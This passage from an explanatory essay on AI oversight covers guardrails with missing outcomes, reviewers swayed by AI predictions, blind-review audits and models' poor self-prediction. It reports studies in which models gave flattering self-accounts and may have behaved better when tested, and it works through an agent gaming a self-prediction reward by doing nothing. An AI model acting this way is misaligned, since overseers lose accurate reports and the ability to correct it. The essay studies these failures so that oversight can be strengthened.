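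Experts can also estimate what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) tries this for forecasts of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine whether doctors ever see the outcome. It evaluates a model by ordinary measures when the outcome is certain, and against experts' estimates when it isn't. Developers of a guardrail could also keep observed outcomes separate from experts' estimates, so that nobody mistakes one for the other. But if a mistaken assumption led the guardrail to block an action, the experts may hold the same assumption.

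Where the evidence remains thin, the developers can work with a range of possible risks. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines which risks are compatible with an incomplete record. For the database changes, the record alone is compatible with any risk from 0% to 100%. If simulations and experts narrow this to 30–70%, a cautious guardrail would act on the 70%.

Valdrighi and colleagues build such ranges into retraining, using the real outcome where there is one and otherwise a worst-case penalty based on the range. They prove a limit on how much the model produced by one round of this retraining can differ from the one that complete records would have produced. For a common type of model, the limit is proportional to the share of outcomes that are missing, multiplied by the average width of their ranges. Narrowing the range for the database changes from 100 points to 40 would therefore cut the limit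 by 60%. In their lending experiments, the method performed almost as well as retraining with every outcome.

The cautious guardrail keeps blocking the 50 harmless changes, so it never collects the evidence needed to release them. *Hidden Tails* ranks missing outcomes by how much uncertainty each would remove relative to the resources needed to observe it, which could help developers decide what to test first.

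### Predicting what the overseer would decide

Developers may find it easier to ask whether a person would approve of an action than to define harm. Paul Christiano's early version of this idea was an approval-directed agent, which takes whichever action its overseer would rate most highly after careful thought, rather than pursuing a goal of its own. The overseer can't rate every action, so the agent has to predict most of the ratings.

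Many chatbots are now trained partly using a similar prediction. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposal to repeat this process, with each generation of reward models helping to train more capable ones.

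A reviewer can approve an unsafe patch. Suppose she would approve 90 of 100 patches, and 8 of those 90 contain a flaw she can't see. A perfect predictor of her verdicts would pass all 8 flawed patches.

### When the reviewer sees the prediction first

Companies often show reviewers the predicted verdict before the reviewers decide, and this can change the verdict. Suppose reviewers working alone would approve 60% of a certain type of action, but their approval rate moves halfway towards the rate the predictor announces. If it announces 80%, they approve 70%. An audit then finds an error of 10 points, although the prediction is 20 points above the reviewers' rate when working alone.

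If the reviewers move nine-tenths of the way toward the predicted rate, they approve 78%, and the prediction seems to be off by only 2 points. Retraining on their verdicts would eventually bring the prediction back to 60%, but after ten rounds it would still be 67%. If the reviewers fully follow the predictor, every predicted rate comes true, so their verdicts can't be used to detect any error.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then judged the same images after a two-week break with an AI's estimates. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases, wrong advice overturned a judgement that had been correct. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate, and its influence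 grew under time pressure. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Since everyone worked alone first, some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency between the two sittings.

A verdict that gives an AI's advice half the weight is a weak check on that AI, even though this weighting can be sensible. If two estimates are independent and equally good, their average is usually better than either.

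Checking the facts doesn't necessarily help. In one of Recchia and colleagues' studies, participants read long answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and researched the claims online. They became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. In another study, 192 people discussed difficult questions with the same model, which was known to get 75% of them right. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate on questions the model had got wrong, but not overall.

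Accuracy figures can also fail to reflect a change in how people decide. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) separately measures how well people tell cases apart and how readily they say yes. It compares AI aids that recommend an answer with aids built around hypotheses for the user to consider. The recommendations made people say yes more readily but did not make them better at telling the cases apart.

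The problem remains when the reviewer is an AI. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that showing an AI judge a false claim in advance can change its verdict, even when it can inspect the evidence. The paper also reports that suppressing such changes can remove helpful corrections.

### Reviewing a random sample blind

A company can measure this influence by hiding the predicted verdict from its reviewers in a random sample of cases. The counterfactual oracle method also hides answers at random, but here they only need to be hidden from the reviewers.

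Suppose the predictor recommends approving 1,000 actions. Reviewers see the recommendation for 900 of them and reject 45, or 5%. They judge the other 100, chosen at random, without seeing the recommendation, and reject 12%. Because the choice was random, the 7-point difference is a rough estimate of how much the recommendation swayed them, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 13.5 points. The 12% is also a fairer measure than the 5% of how often the predictor misjudges what its reviewers would decide on their own.

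The sample has to be random. If the company used blind review only where the predictor was unsure, it would miss the predictor's confident mistakes. The sample should also include actions that the predictor recommended rejecting, or the company wouldn't learn how many of those the reviewers would have approved.

Reviewers who can't see the AI's recommendation lose advice that might have helped them, as it helped the pathologists. One way to avoid this, listed in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the recommendation and then let them revise it. The company keeps both verdicts, though each case takes longer. The same work suggests asking reviewers for reasons when they agree with the AI as well as when they disagree, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. *From Matching Models to Recruiting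 Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, recommends experiments that compare people working alone with people who see an AI's prediction, with and without its reasons.

None of these methods would find the 8 flawed patches, because blind reviewers would approve them too. The company could find them only by tracking what happened after it installed them.

### Asking an AI what it would do

A company can't test its agent in every situation, so it may want to ask the agent how it would behave. The agent might seem best placed to know. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict that same behaviour. Other researchers replied that models are generally better at predicting similar models, and a model is most similar to itself.

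Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran a much broader test with nine evaluations of AI behaviour and 12 model entries from six companies, counting three of the most advanced models twice, with and without extended reasoning. One evaluation measured how often a model gave up a correct answer in each academic subject when the user pushed back. The researchers then asked for predictions of these rates and calculated their correlation with the measured ones. The correlation is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the behaviour, and 0 if they don't track it at all.

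| What the predictor had to go on | Whose behaviour the question was about | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model's own | 0.04 |
| A description of the situation | AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's past behaviour | The model's own | 0.19 |
| The model's past behaviour | The model's, with another AI answering | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The model's own | 0.24 |
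| The exact test questions | AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Other models' own, averaged | 0.35 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. Given the same history, an outside AI predicted the model better than the model predicted itself (the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.02 to 0.19). With the exact questions, asking about the model rather than about AI agents in general made no clear difference. The best predictor was how other models had actually behaved, with a correlation of 0.53. The most advanced models were not detectably better at describing themselves, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

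The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was that their answers were more flattering. Given only a description, they put their own rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points below those they gave for AI agents in general. A model's denial that it would do something therefore gives an overseer little reassurance. The researchers couldn't tell whether models recognised the evaluations as tests, which might have made them behave better than usual.

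Simulated situations did little better than asking. Blandfort and Pawar measured how models behaved in newly generated scenarios resembling the real tests, and found a correlation of only 0.14 with behavior in the real tests. Developers who use simulations to fill gaps in a guardrail's records should check the simulations against any real outcomes they have.

Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained separate forecasters instead. One forecaster read the prompt, the reasoning and the answer from one run of a model, and predicted how likely the model was to give the same answer again. To get the correct figures for training, the researchers ran the model 10 times on each prompt. If six of the other nine runs agreed with the one the forecaster had read, the correct figure was 67%. Another forecaster predicted how the answer would change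 if part of the prompt were missing.

On mathematical problems, factual claims and logic puzzles, these forecasters were more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reading the same text, and used less than a ten-thousandth of the estimated computation. But each forecaster began as a copy of the model it predicted, which Levy and colleagues found necessary for good results. A model's internal workings may therefore hold useful information about its behaviour that its own account leaves out. The predicted models were small, and repeating an answer to a puzzle is much simpler than carrying out a long, multi-step task.

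### When a self-prediction changes the behaviour

A language model's statement about itself becomes part of the text it then continues. If an agent has just written that it will ask before deleting files, it may be more likely to ask. Psychologists have described something similar in people, called the mere-measurement effect, in which asking someone about their future behaviour changes it. Blandfort and Pawar point out that tests of self-prediction assume that making a prediction doesn't change the behaviour being predicted.

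Suppose an agent asks permission in 70% of jobs by default, but in 95% if it has said at the start that it will. If the company has it say so at the start of every job, the statement works as a commitment, and it doesn't matter that the agent would otherwise have asked less often. But if testers ask in one conversation whether the agent will seek permission, and the company uses it in others, the agent hasn't made the statement in those conversations and the rate is 70%. Testers can detect the statement's effect by asking the question before a random half of the jobs and comparing the two halves. They should also watch for the opposite effect, since an agent that has said it will probably skip a safety check may become more likely to skip it.

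Rewarding an agent for accurate self-predictions is risky because the agent controls the outcome. An agent that finishes 70% of its tasks, and predicts a 70% chance of finishing each one, has an expected Brier loss of 0.21. If it instead predicts a 0% chance and then does nothing, its loss is zero. Someone else should therefore choose the agent's commitments and reward it for keeping them.

Training a model to describe its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of how much the wording of a question affected their willingness to say yes. All four became better at predicting this effect, but the training also changed it. Afterwards, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated at 0.95 with its old behaviour and 0.85 with its new behaviour. Llama-3.3-70B's behaviour shifted most, and its predictions correlated at 0.74 with the old behaviour and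 0.93 with the new. Developers therefore have to measure the behaviour again after training before they can say how accurately a model predicts it. The improvement was also narrow and didn't carry over to the nine evaluations in general.

A separate forecaster avoids these effects if the agent never sees the forecast, since an agent that reads a prediction about itself can follow or defy it. But if the overseers stop the agent because of the forecast, they won't find out whether the forecast was right.
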